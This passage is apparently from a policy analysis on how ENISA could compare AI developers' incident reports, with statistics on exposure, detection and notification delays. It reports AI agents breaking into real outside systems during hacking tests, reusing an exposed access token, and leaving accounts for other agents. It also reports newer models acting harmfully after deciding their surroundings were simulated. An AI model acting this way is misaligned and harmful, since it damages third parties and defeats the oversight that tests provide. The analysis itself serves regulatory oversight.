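ENISA would need access to developers' reports, which current law does not clearly give it. If it had that access, it could proceed in these steps:

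1. Set the rules in advance. ENISA would fix the period, the definition of an incident and the closing date for reports. Every developer would file a return, even if it had found nothing.
2. Match the reports. ENISA would link reports about the same event and keep separate totals for incidents, victim organisations and underlying causes.
3. Recode a sample. Outside coders would check every serious incident and a random sample of the others, without seeing the developer's name or its original codes. They would also read some transcripts that the developer had classed as harmless, since checking only the reported incidents would never reveal missing ones. ENISA would drop any field on which the coders often disagreed.
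4. Adjust for exposure and detection. ENISA would calculate a rate for each type of use and correct it with the results from planted cases.
5. State the uncertainty. Each rate would have a range, and ENISA would not rank two developers if the data could not separate them.
6. Decide whether to name companies. ENISA would make this decision for each measure, according to how reliable it was.

Matching the 2026 incidents across developers would be difficult. OpenAI (2026) describes a test run by Irregular in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Anthropic describes a nearly identical incident with Opus 4.7 in an Irregular test. The two companies may have used the same exercise and even attacked the same victim, and ENISA could ask Irregular whether they did. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular typically runs at least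 thousands of simulations across several models before a release. Its records could also show how many times each developer's models took the same test, which would be a much better denominator than each company's own total.

Tests and ordinary use have to be adjusted for exposure separately. The following invented example assumes that two developers detect and report every incident.

| | Company C | Company D |
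|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | 8 incidents in 100,000 runs | 2 incidents in 10,000 runs |
| Ordinary use | 1 incident in 900,000 runs | 3 incidents in 990,000 runs |
| Total | 9 incidents in 1,000,000 runs | 5 incidents in 1,000,000 runs |

Company C has a lower incident rate than Company D in both hacking tests (8 per 100,000 against 20) and ordinary use (about a third of Company D's rate). It looks worse overall only because it runs ten times as many hacking tests. A regulator that compared the totals would discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour before a model is released.

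Public records of serious incidents would name the developer, while near-miss totals would stay confidential. ENISA should attach developers' names to adjusted incident rates only if the exposure and detection figures have passed an independent check.

### Small numbers

The procedure works much better with dozens of incidents than with a handful. Suppose two developers have the same exposure and detection, and one reports ten incidents and the other five. If their true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 30% of the time. With 40 incidents against 20, the figure would be about 1%. A count of zero is also weak evidence of a low rate when exposure is small. If a developer finds no incidents in 100,000 runs with a perfect search, its true rate could still be as high as about three per 100,000.

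Even if ENISA knew exactly what share of incidents each company detected, it could conclude only that Company B probably had more incidents on average than Company A, not how many more. Allowing for chance, Company A's nine reports at 90% detection could reflect an underlying average of between 5 and 19 incidents, and Company B's six reports at 20% detection could reflect between 11 and 65.

These calculations assume that incidents are independent of one another. One configuration error can cause several, so the real uncertainty is often greater.

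AISI's test is the best available comparison of models from different developers, because AISI gave them the same kind of task and reviewed every run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of 35 (3%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 11–35% and 1–15%. If the two models were equally likely to take such actions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

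That is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 behaved worse in this test, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed, so even its single bad run was partly connected to another developer's model. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs. Comparing the number of actions, 17 against 2, would exaggerate the difference because one agent took most of the 17.

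A single run can also give the wrong impression of a model. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Gaming and penalties for candour

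Once a ranking affects a company's reputation, it has an incentive to choose flattering figures. It could lower its incident rate by adding millions of short, harmless runs, or lower its count by combining several break-ins into one incident. It could also outsource its riskiest tests and leave them out of its exposure figures. Carmakers face similar suspicions. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA accusing Tesla of exaggerating the safety of its driving software, partly by comparing different kinds of crash outcomes.

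Fixed categories of use would make it harder to hide risky runs among harmless ones. ENISA should also count tests that outside companies run for a developer, and check a sample of the exposure figures against computer logs. A company could still run easier hacking tests, so ENISA would also need to know how difficult the tests were.

Penalising candour is a bigger danger than gaming the figures because it could affect even honest companies. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it searched more records. If a regulator treated that as a worse safety record, other developers would have a reason not to look for incidents. Adjusting for detection reduces this problem only if the detection estimate is good. ENISA could also show how each incident was discovered and avoid penalising companies for incidents they found themselves and reported promptly.

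In the German wiki case, by contrast, outside researchers discovered what OpenAI's agents were doing. Incidents first found by outsiders should lower a developer's estimated detection share, so that a developer that misses such activity does not score better than one that finds and reports something similar.

### Comparisons that work with few incidents

Notification delay is one of the fairest measures because it can be calculated without estimating exposure. For each known incident, ENISA would calculate the time between when the developer discovered it and when the developer first messaged the victim. ENISA could publish each delay, which would be more informative than an average of three or four.

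The measure still needs rules for whether to count weekends and which notifications to include. Anthropic took three days to tell its first two victims, but only one of those was a working day. AISI told OpenAI about its incident six days after finding it, but OpenAI was the developer of one of the models, not a victim. Combining the two delays would mix notices to victims with notices to developers.

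The starting point matters most when comparing notification delays. Counting from late May, when OpenAI staff noticed problems, the company would have taken roughly eight weeks to tell Hugging Face, although the main intrusion was still weeks away in May. ENISA could measure the delay from the first evidence that an agent had reached an outside system, even if the staff who saw it did not recognise its importance. Otherwise, a company could shorten its reported delay by being slow to confirm a discovery.

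The time between a break-in and its discovery is harder to compare. Anthropic took more than six months to find its January incident, but a company that never searches its old transcripts would have no such delay to report. ENISA should publish this figure separately, with the dates of the transcripts each developer has searched.

ENISA could also compare who discovered each incident. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI made the connection, while the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. A single case can reveal a specific weakness in a developer's monitoring, but not how often that monitoring fails.

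A common simulated test would reveal more about the models' own behaviour than a handful of real incidents. An outside laboratory could put models from several developers through the same exercise 100 times each, with the same safeguards, and read every transcript. It would know each model's exposure exactly and miss very little of what the models did. With that many runs, a difference as large as the one Anthropic found between Mythos 5 and its newer models, about 80% against 30%, would be clear. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rates in such a test may not match their behaviour on the real internet.
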